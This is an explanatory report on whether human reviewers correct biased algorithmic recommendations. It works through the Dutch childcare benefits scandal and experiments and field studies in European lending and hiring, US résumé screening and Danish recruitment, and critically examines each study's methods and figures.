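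The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million in November 2021 for three violations: storing Dutch citizens' second nationalities, using nationality in the risk score, and using it to search for organised fraud. The tax authority was fined a further €3.7 million in April 2022 over its register of suspected fraud, according to *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a timeline of privacy cases by the law firm Holla. A broader parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the risk score had led to unequal treatment and stigma, and that the tax authority had made no statistical correction for bias.

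The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received that amount or more. According to government figures from January 2024, about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model selected had been recognised as victims. Most of the model's selections concerned rent benefit, which the childcare compensation scheme was not designed to cover.

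Parents the model selected can receive compensation if they were then treated harshly. Amnesty objected that the compensation scheme offered no effective redress for the discrimination itself. In December 2024, Dienst Toeslagen still called it an open question whether using the model called for separate compensation.

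## Bank and personnel staff who were told the AI was discriminatory

The Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit claims did not know why the software had selected particular claims. By contrast, in a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, researchers told bank and personnel staff that an AI system took gender and nationality into account and showed them how much weight it gave to each. The staff could follow the system's advice or ignore it.

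Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues presented the results at a conference in 2024, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Their longer 2025 account, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, adds what the staff earned, how they rated the AI and what some of them said afterwards.

### From sums to job applicants

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants in two tasks. In the first, applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four small numbers as possible, such as 2 + 4 + 3 + 7. They averaged 61 correct sums. The second was a trust game, a standard experiment in economics. Each applicant imagined receiving a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which would grow to 300 points, and then decided how much of the 300 to pay back. They paid back 108 points on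 average.

The researchers used the sums as a proxy for performance at work and the repayments as a proxy for creditworthiness. They therefore knew how well each applicant would do, which they could not have known with invented CVs.

They used these results to train four models, two for hiring and two for lending. Each model predicted whether an applicant would be among the top 30%. The two "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score based on applicants' answers about their motivation and confidence. The two "generic" models used the same information plus gender and nationality. The researchers had first tried to correct the bias statistically, but could not correct it for gender and nationality at the same time, so they left both out of the fair models. This reduced accuracy from about 91% to 84.5%. A model that rejected everyone would have been 70% accurate.

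In the summer of 2023, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in the two countries each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. 460 professionals worked without AI, 474 with a fair model and 477 with a generic one. Of all the participants, 44% had worked in their field for more than five years, and 55% often used decision-support software.

The choices involved real money. Personnel staff earned four points for every sum that a person they hired solved correctly, minus a wage of 100 points. Bank staff earned whatever the borrowers they chose paid back.

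### What the staff knew about the AI

Before seeing any applicants, the professionals stated which characteristics mattered to them and which type of person they preferred. Those who worked with AI then saw the same information for the AI, in the same format. The generic hiring model gave gender high importance and favored men. It gave nationality low importance and favored Germans. Its users read in the instructions that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Users of the fair models read that relying on them would avoid discrimination by gender or nationality.

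The professionals also had to answer a question about whether their system discriminated. The researchers excluded about a third of the people who started the survey because they failed its comprehension checks, so those who remained are unlikely to have missed the warning.

For each pair, the screen showed a grade for every characteristic, from two minuses to two pluses, and an overall grade. This made the bias fairly easy to remove. If a man gets two pluses for gender and a woman gets two minuses, he may come out ahead overall even though she has the better grade for education and they are equal in everything else. A reviewer who ignores the gender row will see that the woman is the stronger applicant.

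But the professionals had little incentive to do this. They earned more if they picked someone who was good at sums or repaid a lot, but nothing extra for treating men and women equally. When they were asked afterwards whether it had been acceptable to choose by gender or nationality in this exercise, their answers averaged slightly above "rarely" on a scale from "never" to "always". They had been warned that the AI could make them discriminate, but some of them may not have minded doing so.

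### How closely they followed it

Staff followed the fair and generic models equally often, but didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Someone who followed the AI in one decision out of ten and tossed a coin for the rest would get the same result.

This may be partly because the researchers never paired applicants whose overall grades were more than two steps apart, so nobody had to choose between a very strong applicant and a very weak one. In a US résumé-screening experiment, people followed biased recommendations much more closely, so 55% is not a general estimate of AI's influence.

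The table compares the applicants staff chose with those the AI recommended. The lending rows show the average repayment in points, and the hiring rows show the average number of correct sums.

| Task and model | Chosen without AI | Chosen with AI | Recommended by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, fair | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Lending, generic | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Hiring, fair | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
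| Hiring, generic | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Staff who worked alone did no better than picking applicants at random, and AI didn't noticeably help. A personnel manager who followed every recommendation of the generic model would have hired people who solved 4.9 more sums, worth about 84 cents. The discriminatory models were the most profitable to follow, so staff who wanted to avoid discrimination had to give up some money.

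These figures may overstate how well the AI performs. The researchers drew the applicants in the pairs from the same 528 people whose results they had used to train the models, and they had no separate test set. A model can do well on people in its training data and much worse on others. Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated how well the models would generalise, but say they wanted to study the people using the models rather than build the best possible ones.

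The researchers describe the staff's behaviour as algorithm aversion, by which they mean rejecting advice that would have led to better results. This is a looser use of the term than in the Heartland experiment, because they did not test whether staff would have followed the same advice from a person. The staff may have distrusted machines, or they may have preferred their own judgement to anyone else's.

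### What happened to women and Italians

Without AI, staff slightly favoured women. When choosing between a man and a woman who were otherwise alike, they picked the woman about 54% of the time, according to the regression in Gaudeul and colleagues' longer account. Staff who used a fair model did not show this preference, while those who used a generic model, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women.

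The researchers' descriptions of this last result differ, however. The conference paper and the summary of the longer account both report discrimination against women. The detailed results in the longer account show only that the generic models reduced the bias against men, and that male staff swung to a bias against women. It seems safe to conclude that the generic models moved choices towards men, but less certain that women ended up at a disadvantage across the whole group.

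The results for nationality depended on the staff's own nationality. The same regression implies that, without AI, German staff chose an Italian over an otherwise similar German about 44% of the time. Italian staff did so about 51% of the time, which is almost neutral. The generic models, which favoured Germans, led to discrimination against Italian applicants, and the shift was larger among Italian staff than among German staff.

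The fair models did not remove the German staff's bias against Italians. It is unclear why advice that ignored gender ended the gender preference when advice that ignored nationality did not end this one. Staff may have cared less about gender, which they rated the least important of the six characteristics, so other information about the applicants may have displaced it more easily.

### How weak advice can change the outcome

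EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that reviewers largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) warns that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. These public summaries from the Joint Research Centre can seem contradictory, because it may be unclear how a biased model could change whom staff chose if they ignored most of its advice.

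But advice can be weak and still matter if it always pushes in the same direction. Suppose a recruitment agency has 1,000 pairs, each made up of a man and an equally good woman. Working alone, its staff choose the woman in 540 pairs. The agency then buys software that recommends the man every time. Staff follow it in one pair out of ten and decide the other nine as they did before. They now choose

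0.9 × 540 = 486 women

and 514 men. A preference for women has become a slight preference for men, although the staff ignored the software 90% of the time.

Individual recruiters would be unlikely to notice, because a recruiter who decides only 12 pairs will choose, on average, 0.65 fewer women than before.

A small gap can also grow if applicants pass through several stages. In the example, women's selection rate is 48.6% and men's is 51.4%, a ratio of 0.95. If the agency selects at these same rates for a longlist, a shortlist and a final list, the overall ratio falls to about 0.85.

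The agency's staff did protect women from most of the software's bias, since they would have chosen no women if they had always followed its advice. But they did so by ignoring advice in general rather than by noticing which advice was biased, so they would have ignored good advice just as often. Similarly, the staff in the experiment followed the fair and generic models equally.

### Overrides that suit the reviewer

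When the researchers asked about preferences at the start, 51% of the professionals favoured men and 60% favoured Germans. Most favoured people like themselves, especially people of their own nationality. Those who stated a stronger preference for women or Italians chose them more often.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that staff overrode the fair models to favour the applicants they preferred, and followed the generic models more often when the recommendations matched their preferences. Both patterns can arise even if nobody trusts the AI more when it agrees with them. Suppose a recommendation in favour of a German raises everyone's chance of choosing that person by five percentage points. Anna, who prefers to hire Germans, would choose the German 60% of the time without the recommendation and 65% with it. Marco, who prefers to hire Italians, goes from 40% to 45%. Anna agrees with the AI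 far more often than Marco does, even though it influences them equally.

The experiment's results look more like this example than like selective trust. Personal preferences had about the same effect on staff's choices whether they had a fair model, a generic model or no AI. An employer therefore can't tell whom the software influences just by counting how often each recruiter agrees with it. A record of overrides would still be useful, because it could show that most of Marco's overrides favour Italians.

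The researchers also tested an idea from economic theory, that even a fair AI could help biased people discriminate more effectively. For example, a manager might hire a man unless a woman can solve at least ten more sums than he can. A woman who can solve 65 applies against a man who can solve 58. If an accurate AI reveals these numbers, the manager hires the man, because the gap is only seven. Without the AI, the manager has to guess, and might overestimate the gap at 12 and hire the woman. If the manager underestimates it, the man gets the job, as he would have with the AI, so in this case the woman has a chance only when the manager doesn't know the true gap.

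If this had happened in the experiment, preferences would have affected choices more when staff had AI. They did not, but this doesn't rule out the danger, because the staff took so little notice of the AI that it could hardly have made their discrimination more precise. A reviewer who trusted an accurate system might behave more like the manager in the example.

Asking reviewers about a system is also a poor way to check it. Staff who used the generic models were told in the instructions that these models took gender and nationality into account, but on average they rated them no less fair than users of the fair models rated theirs. Staff who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed its recommendations.

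### Loyalty to the company

The researchers later interviewed 13 of the participants, seven of whom also joined group workshops. They were volunteers, and only four were German, so their views may not be typical. They generally liked using AI to process data but were less keen on letting it guide decisions, especially important ones. One would have accepted the AI's help with financing a car but not a house.

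Several thought their job was to represent their employer. Some told the researchers they would accept biased recommendations if these matched company policy. One participant from the finance sector asked whether the AI should serve the candidate or the bank, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their employer had a way to prevent discrimination by AI.

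A reviewer can also see a group characteristic as useful information. When comparing an Italian woman with a German man, one participant reasoned that wages and working conditions were probably somewhat better in Germany. Someone who thinks like this may consider a system that favours Germans well informed rather than biased.

The participants wanted to know how their decisions had turned out. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower will repay, and it never learns whether someone it rejected would have repaid. Without this information, staff can't tell whether they were right to override the AI. The participants also asked for guidance on when to override it.

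Gaudeul and colleagues conclude from these conversations that reviewers go along with discriminatory AI if it serves their organisation's norms and goals. This is plausible, but it rests on what people said they would do. The staff in the experiment had no employer to please, and the researchers did not test whether a company's instructions would have changed their choices.

The researchers recommend that organisations give reviewers rules for overriding AI, ask them to explain their overrides, and check both the software and the final decisions for bias. They link these proposals to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which deals with human oversight. An organisation that tests only its software could confirm that the model is fair but miss that its German recruiters still favour Germans.

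### How a real bank differs

The two tasks, adding numbers for five minutes and deciding whether to share a windfall with a stranger, only loosely resemble doing a job and repaying a mortgage. Workshop participants thought the exercise was relevant to their work but said real applications contain more information. Some questioned the use of income in hiring and education in lending, and others found the grades too crude.

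German banks also divide the work differently, according to *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an interview-based report from the Berlin research institute HIIG. Many use a traffic-light system in which green leads to approval, red leads to rejection, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst. Staff who meet customers can see the credit score but can't overrule a clear result on their own. Most of these systems follow fixed rules rather than using modern AI.

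Analysts who see mainly yellow cases have little chance to correct bias in the green and red ones. Suppose 100 immigrants and 100 other people with the same finances apply for loans. The system gives 40 of the immigrants a red light, but only 20 of the others. Even if the analysts treat every yellow case fairly, the additional 20 immigrants will not get a loan unless someone asks for an exception.

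One adviser told the institute about applicants on parental leave who seemed unlikely to qualify for a mortgage until a colleague suggested processing their application by hand. A person who knows that a drop in income is temporary can correct a rule that treats it as permanent. The staff in the experiment could not do this because they had only six facts about each applicant, all of which the generic models also had.

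However, they knew far more about the AI than many bank employees know about their systems. Some of the employees HIIG interviewed were unsure whether their bank used AI or fixed rules. If staff who had just read a warning about discrimination did not correct it, employees who were never warned seem even less likely to. But employees making real decisions may be more careful, because they may have to justify a decision to a customer or a supervisor.

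### Managers who ignore unwelcome ratings

Reviewers can also override a system to avoid an awkward conversation. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys, published in *The Accounting Review*. They asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate an imaginary employee with the help of an algorithm that scored customer relationships. The researchers randomly varied whether the algorithm recommended a high or low rating.

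About 60% of managers used the algorithm's rating when it was high, but only about 42% did when it was low. Managers who were reluctant to give a low rating tended to worry about damaging their relationship with the employee, and didn't seem to think the algorithm was technically flawed.

The researchers also varied how much control managers had. Letting managers adjust the final score made them no more willing to use a low rating. When managers could instead change how much weight the algorithm gave to different parts of the customer feedback, 63% used the low rating, so the gap disappeared. *Using Algorithms to be Lenient*, a 2022 conference abstract that appears to describe an earlier version of the study, attributes this effect to managers' feeling that they understood how the algorithm worked. When the rating was high, the type of control made no difference, perhaps because managers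 did not want to question good news.

Managers who use the algorithm more don't necessarily give more accurate ratings. A manager who can change the weights might choose ones that make a weak employee look better, and then accept the result. A company that offers this option should check whether managers mostly change the weights in the employee's favour.

The study measured leniency, a directional bias like that of an over-optimistic loan-loss estimate, rather than group bias. But leniency could lead to group bias if managers are closer to some employees than to others. Suppose the algorithm gives low ratings to 50 men and 50 women who performed equally badly. Their managers, who are mostly men and often have lunch with the male employees, raise the ratings of 35 men and 23 women. They override 58 of the 100 ratings, the same share as in the experiment. The algorithm treated both groups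 equally, but 27 women and only 15 men are left with a low rating that could keep them from getting a bonus or a promotion.

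## A US résumé-screening experiment with biased recommendations

People in an American experiment followed AI advice much more closely than the bank and personnel staff in the European experiment, who followed it only weakly. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job applicants with the help of recommendations that favoured white men, favoured men of another race, or treated both alike. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured that group to about the same degree.

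### Five résumés in four minutes

The researchers recruited participants in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and paid each $8.65 for about 25 minutes. Some participants screened applicants for high-status jobs with average salaries of about $110,000 to $135,000, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer. Others screened applicants for low-status jobs that paid about $30,000 to $35,000, such as housekeeper and usher. There were eight occupations of each kind.

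In each round, participants read a job description and five résumés, all from men. Two of the men were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and of a different race, which helped disguise the study's purpose. Participants had four minutes to read everything and choose three men to interview.

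To make the four good résumés equal in quality, the researchers generated work histories with ChatGPT, asked 40 other people to rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings for each occupation. They then added names and club memberships that signalled race, such as treasurer of an Asian student union.

The researchers excluded rounds in which a participant picked the unqualified man. In each remaining round, the participant had chosen three of the four qualified men, either both white men and one of the other two, or one white man and both of the others. The researchers counted how often participants chose both white men.

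Participants worked without AI in the first round. In the other three, they saw a green tick or a red cross next to each name. With neutral recommendations, one white man and one man from the other group got ticks. With severely biased recommendations, both men from one group got ticks and neither man from the other did. A third set was moderately biased. Unlike the European staff, participants got no warning about bias. The researchers told them only that the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled people's decisions and saved time.

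### Where the moderate bias came from

The researchers set the ticks and crosses that participants saw, rather than using a real hiring system. To make the moderate bias realistic, they measured how strongly three real language models favoured white candidates.

These were embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The models can rank résumés by how closely their numbers match those of a job description. The researchers combined the work histories with different names and club memberships to make 16,384 résumés, and ranked them against eight versions of each job description. They then counted the candidates of each race in the top 10%.

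If the models had ignored race, white candidates would have made up about half of the top 10% in each comparison. For high-status jobs, their average share was 83.5% in the comparison with Black candidates, 76.5% with Asian candidates and 61% with Hispanic candidates, or about 74% overall. The models also favoured white candidates for low-status jobs. The researchers used these rates for recommendations moderately biased towards white candidates, and reversed them for an equally strong bias against white candidates.

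Real employers' systems may be more or less biased than this. All three models were built on the same underlying language model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The test also used many résumés that were identical apart from the signs of race, so even a small bonus for white names could decide who reached the top 10%. The same bonus would probably matter less among applicants whose experience varied widely.

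### How closely people copied the recommendations

The table shows how often the recommendations favoured white candidates and how often people chose mostly white candidates, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
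| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

For high-status jobs, people without AI chose mostly white candidates 49% of the time, so on average they favoured neither group. When the AI was moderately biased towards white candidates, this rose to 75%, almost the same as the AI's own 74%. Severe bias raised it to 90%, and severe bias in the other direction cut it to 9%. People corrected a little of the severe bias, but there is no sign that they corrected the moderate bias. The pattern did not differ clearly between the comparisons with Black, Asian and Hispanic candidates.

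The match at the moderate level is less exact than it looks. The researchers had to discard some neutral and moderate rounds because of a mistake in the recommendations. They also excluded rounds in which people picked the unqualified man, which left 1,526 of the 2,300 rounds. Each moderate figure in the table is therefore probably based on only about 70 rounds, so chance could easily shift a figure of 75% by ten points either way.

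Similar rates also don't prove that people followed each recommendation. Suppose an AI system favours white candidates in 74 rounds out of 100, and reviewers choose mostly white candidates in 75. The reviewers may have agreed with the system in 99 rounds, or they may have overruled it 20 times when it favoured white candidates and 21 times when it favoured other candidates.

Severe bias is easier to interpret because the recommendations always favoured the same group. Even there, about half the people would have made a mostly white choice without any advice. The result is what one would expect if people followed the AI 81% of the time and otherwise decided as they had without it:

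0.81 + 0.19 × 0.493 ≈ 0.90.

The same 81% is consistent with severe bias against white candidates, because 0.19 × 0.493 ≈ 0.09. The figure for the European staff was only about 10%.

Even a mostly white selection included one of the other two qualified men, so the 90% also does not mean that white men got 90% of the interviews. The table below converts the figures for high-status jobs into selection rates.

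| Recommendations | White candidates interviewed | Other qualified candidates interviewed | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% | 1.01 |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 88% | 63% | 0.71 |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 95% | 55% | 0.58 |

Both biased conditions fall below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. If a severely biased system had filled all three places on its own, always choosing both white men and one of the others, the ratio would have been 0.50. Human review raised it to only 0.58, even though people working without the system treated the groups equally.

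That equal treatment may not be typical of employers, since the field experiments that Fabris and colleagues cite found discrimination against Black applicants. People may be more careful when they know researchers are watching, and club names that mention race may have made some participants suspicious.

### People who thought little of the advice

After the screening, the researchers asked participants what they thought of the recommendations. Only 8% called them poor, but the recommendations changed even these participants' choices. For high-status jobs, they were 44.6 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates when the AI was severely biased against white candidates than when they had no AI recommendations.

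The size of this effect is very uncertain. Eight per cent of 528 is about 42 people, and probably only about ten of them screened applicants for high-status jobs with advice biased in this way. The result suggests that a low opinion of the advice doesn't reliably protect people from its influence, but it doesn't show how much protection a low opinion gives.

A larger group, 15%, said the recommendations had not been important to their decisions. Their choices moved by an average of only 4 points when severe bias matched common stereotypes, by favouring white men for high-status jobs and other men for low-status ones. Their choices moved by 49 points when the bias contradicted the stereotypes.

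Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice bias more easily when it follows a familiar stereotype. Alternatively, participants who chose Black or Hispanic men for well-paid jobs may have believed they were acting on their own wish to be fair, and attributed little of the decision to the AI. These patterns came from an exploratory analysis and need to be tested in a new experiment. But as in Europe, people's reports of how much they relied on the AI did not reliably match what they had done.

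### Taking an implicit association test first

All participants also took an implicit association test, which some employers use in training on unconscious bias. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures. For example, a participant presses one key for white faces and words such as "competent", and another for Black faces and words such as "incapable". The pairing later changes, so Black faces share a key with "competent". Someone who is faster with the first pairing is thought to associate white people more strongly with high status.

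The researchers randomly assigned people to take the test before or after screening résumés. For high-status jobs, those who took it first were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the change appeared in low-status jobs instead, where those who took the test first were about 13 percentage points less likely to favour Asian men.

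The evidence for this effect is mixed. The order of the tasks significantly affected how people treated high-status jobs compared with low-status ones, in the statistical sense. But when the researchers compared the two orders for particular jobs and groups, none of the differences was significant. The test may have made choices less stereotypical, but the experiment doesn't reliably show for whom.

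The University of Washington, where three of the four researchers work, announced that bias dropped 13% when participants began with the test. That figure oversimplifies the result. Choosing fewer Asian men for low-status jobs, such as usher, counts as less stereotypical but doesn't help Asian men who want those jobs. And since people without AI had no clear racial preference on average, a shift towards Black candidates is not necessarily a reduction in bias.

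People who took the test first were 13% more likely to select candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for a job. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, mistakenly describes these as candidates the AI was biased against, but in some conditions they were the men the AI recommended. The effect of taking the test first did not clearly depend on which recommendations people saw, so there is little evidence that it helped them resist the AI.

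Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices either. Wilson and colleagues therefore think other reminders about stereotypes might work just as well. An employer could try one by randomly assigning recruiters to see the reminder before or after a batch of applications and comparing whom they selected.

### Do recruiters follow biased AI 90% of the time?

The participants were members of the public who had signed up for online studies, although Norton's headline applies the 90% figure to recruiters in general. Many reported experience hiring or managing employees, but the researchers did not select them as recruiters. The 90% figure also comes only from cases where the recommendations for high-status jobs were severely biased. For moderate bias, which resembled the bias of real models, the closest figure is 75%, and that includes people who would have made the same choice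 anyway.

Experience made no clear difference in the study, which is some reason to think that recruiters would also have followed the recommendations. But professionals who screen applicants every day differ from people who once managed a small team. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which provides field evidence of Danish recruiters correcting a biased list, cites earlier research in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI.

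A bigger problem for the headline is that the four main candidates were equally qualified. Participants had to reject one good applicant and often had no strong reason to choose between them. The AI's green tick gave them a reason, and following it did not leave the imaginary employer with weaker candidates.

The experiment doesn't show what people would do if the AI recommended a clearly worse candidate, because the researchers never had it recommend the one clearly weaker man in each round. Many reviewers might overrule the AI if, for example, it recommended a white applicant who had managed building projects for two years over a Black applicant who had done so for eight.

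A biased AI can still do a lot of harm when it only breaks ties between applicants. Suppose a company has 20 interview places, and 12 applicants obviously deserve one. The other eight places go to people from a group of 40 similar applicants, half of them white. Reviewers with no racial preference would choose about four white applicants and four others. If they copied an AI that favoured white applicants 74% of the time, they would choose about six white applicants and two others. The people hired would be just as good, so their work would give the company no reason to suspect the software.

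Using equally qualified candidates is also a strength of the design, because differences in qualifications can't explain unequal treatment. The experiment is good evidence that advice can introduce group bias into decisions that had none on average, though only weak evidence of how often recruiters accept bad advice.

Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, go further and argue that AI threatens people's ability to make their own decisions. They assume that participants without AI acted on their own beliefs and values. Some may have, but others may have had no view about which of four similar men to reject, so following a recommendation didn't necessarily mean giving up their own opinion. Norton also writes that the AI changed reviewers' idea of a qualified candidate, but the researchers did not ask participants to rate the candidates' qualifications,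 so they could not have measured this.

### Why better AI can make recruiters less careful

People may also accept AI advice because checking it takes effort, as an earlier experiment with professional recruiters suggests. For the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters from an online freelance platform. They had at least a year's experience and charged an average of $40.25 an hour. Each could earn up to $20 extra for accurate decisions.

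The recruiters reviewed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths skills, so each decision had a right answer. The experiment measured accuracy but not group bias.

Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with one of three AI systems, and told those with AI roughly how accurate their system was. The first 12 applications were for practice, and recruiters learned after each one whether they had been right. Those with AI saw its advice from the fifth application on. The table gives approximate results for the remaining 32 applications, calculated from the paper's regressions. The results exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

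| Accuracy of the AI | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| More than 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% system spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% system, and followed their system's advice less often. Dell'Acqua describes users of better AI as "falling asleep at the wheel", meaning that they stop paying attention because they rely on the AI.

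In the model behind this idea, a recruiter weighs the effort of checking against the benefit. Suppose a correct decision is worth €1 to the recruiter, and a check takes €0.20 worth of effort but always finds the right answer, so checking is worth €0.80. If the AI is right 75% of the time, following it is worth only €0.75, so the recruiter checks and gets every decision right. If the AI is right 85% of the time, following it is worth €0.85, so the recruiter stops checking and gets 15% of the decisions wrong, a worse result than with the less accurate AI.

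The experiment supports only part of this. Recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long on each application as those without AI, so the clearest finding is that the weaker system made people slower and perhaps more careful, though they didn't click on significantly more information. The difference in correct decisions between the two systems was only one percentage point and could easily be chance. Recruiters with the weaker system did better on a scale that also counted their confidence in each decision, but that difference was borderline statistically significant.

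Recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time, while the system was right 85% of the time, so checking its recommendations more carefully would not necessarily have led them to the right answer. Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with this system did about ten percentage points worse than the system alone. Collins would remove the recruiters from a simple prediction task like this one. That might improve accuracy, but it would also remove the people who are supposed to catch bias.

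The weaker system helped experienced recruiters more than the others, raising their share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, compared with less than half a point. The near-perfect system raised it by 11 points for experienced recruiters and 17 for the others. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters being more willing to think for themselves, which is useful when the AI makes mistakes but harmful when it doesn't.

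Collins doubts the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the effect on time. The instructions also described the better system as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other as having performed "well" and made "some", so it is unclear whether recruiters reacted to these words or to the accuracy figures. Despite these doubts, the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking" and reports that recruiters with the weaker AI outperformed the others.

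Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a similar idea with different people and a different task, judging whether statements were true with the help of an AI system's probability estimates. People made less effort when the AI was confident, as Dell'Acqua's theory predicts, but the resulting loss was too small to cancel out the benefit of better information. They also gave the AI's estimates too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. The study, revised in August 2026, makes it less likely that better AI generally leads to worse decisions, though it isn't a replication with recruiters and doesn't measure group bias.

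Lack of effort can explain only part of the result. Participants had little time and no bonus for choosing well, so some may have looked at the ticks instead of reading the résumés. But reading every word would not have revealed a better candidate, because the four men were equally good. To detect the bias, participants had to compare the ticks with the candidates' races, and the task gave them no reason to do that.

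Recruiters at work also face pressure to be efficient, which neither experiment reproduced. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), a study of how recruiters use generative AI, participants said they adopted it mainly to be more efficient or profitable, and worried about falling behind competitors. They often used its output even when they thought they could have done better. Some had been embarrassed after posting or sending AI-written messages without reading them. To save time, a recruiter under this pressure may accept a recommendation they suspect is poor.

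## Danish recruiters who corrected a biased recommendation list

People in the American résumé experiment copied most of the bias in the recommendations they saw, but recruiters at the Danish job portal Jobindex removed some of the bias in theirs. Mesut Kaya and Toine Bogers studied 27 months of these recruiters' everyday work, starting in April 2023, for *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*. NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, announced the paper's publication at a 2026 conference on fairness in computing. Kaya worked at Jobindex and was the only author with access to the data.

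### A list that recruiters could use or skip

When an employer advertises a job, a Jobindex recruiter looks for suitable people in the portal's CV database and contacts 15 to 25 of them. Software gives the recruiter a list of 100 recommended candidates. The recruiter can go through this list and then search the database for more people, or skip the list and search from the start. Of the 58,765 jobs in the study, recruiters used the list for 37,070 and skipped it for 21,695.

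In September 2021, Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender and removed names and photos from its search results. Kaya and Bogers therefore inferred gender from first names, using data from about 600,000 people who had stated theirs. The method could classify 94.5% of people and made very few mistakes in tests. The trends were the same when the researchers counted only people who had stated their gender.

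The researchers calculated a monthly selection-rate ratio, which is the share of women with CVs online whom recruiters contacted divided by the same share for men. They calculated the same ratio for the software's recommendations, taking as many names from the top of each list as the recruiter contacted for that job. This shows what the ratio would have been if Jobindex had contacted the top candidates automatically.

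| Candidates | Jobs | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Top recommendations | All | 0.70 |
| Top recommendations | List used | 0.71 |
| Contacted from the list | List used | 0.79 |
| Contacted through later searches | List used | 0.88 |
| All contacted, list and searches combined | List used | 0.85 |
| All contacted | List skipped | 0.81 |

The fairest way to judge the recruiters' review is to compare results for the same jobs. For jobs where recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.71 among the top recommendations and 0.79 among the people they contacted from the list. Including their later searches raised the ratio to 0.85, which is above the four-fifths threshold and about halfway between the software's 0.71 and equal rates.

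The bias in the list may have come from recruiters themselves. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the software learned from choices recruiters made when they could still see names and photos.

### Did the list make recruiters fairer?

Kaya and Bogers go further and conclude that people and AI together produced fairer results than either did alone. This conclusion depends on comparing the combined ratio of 0.854 with the ratio of 0.813 for jobs where recruiters skipped the list. The difference is 0.041, but the paper's text gives it as 0.063, which is the difference between the skipped jobs and the searches made after viewing the list. Kaya and Bogers call the difference statistically significant, but the misprint makes it unclear which comparison they mean.

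A bigger problem is that recruiters chose when to use the list. Jobindex tells them to spend less time on each job in busy periods, so they may have skipped the list then. They may also have skipped it more often for certain occupations. Differences between individual recruiters are a less likely explanation, because they accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the ratio.

The software's own lists suggest that the jobs did differ. The full lists of 100 had an average ratio of 0.642 across all jobs and 0.659 where recruiters used them. If every job counts equally, the average for the skipped jobs must have been about

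(58,765 × 0.642 − 37,070 × 0.659) / 21,695 ≈ 0.61.

So the software recommended relatively fewer women for the skipped jobs before any recruiter acted. This difference, about 0.05, is as large as the one Kaya and Bogers attribute to combining people and AI. In both kinds of job, recruiters ended up about 0.20 above the software's full list. The calculation is rough, but it gives little reason to think that seeing the list made recruiters fairer.

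The ratio of 0.88 for later searches is also easy to misread, because recruiters may already have contacted some of the men through the list. Suppose the database has equal numbers of men and women, and a recruiter who skips the list contacts 12 men and 8 women. Another recruiter contacts five of these men and one of the women from the list, then finds the other seven men and seven women by searching. The second recruiter's searches look balanced, but both recruiters contacted the same 20 people.

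To find out whether the list helps, Jobindex could show it for a random half of its jobs and hide it for the rest.

### What the ratio leaves out

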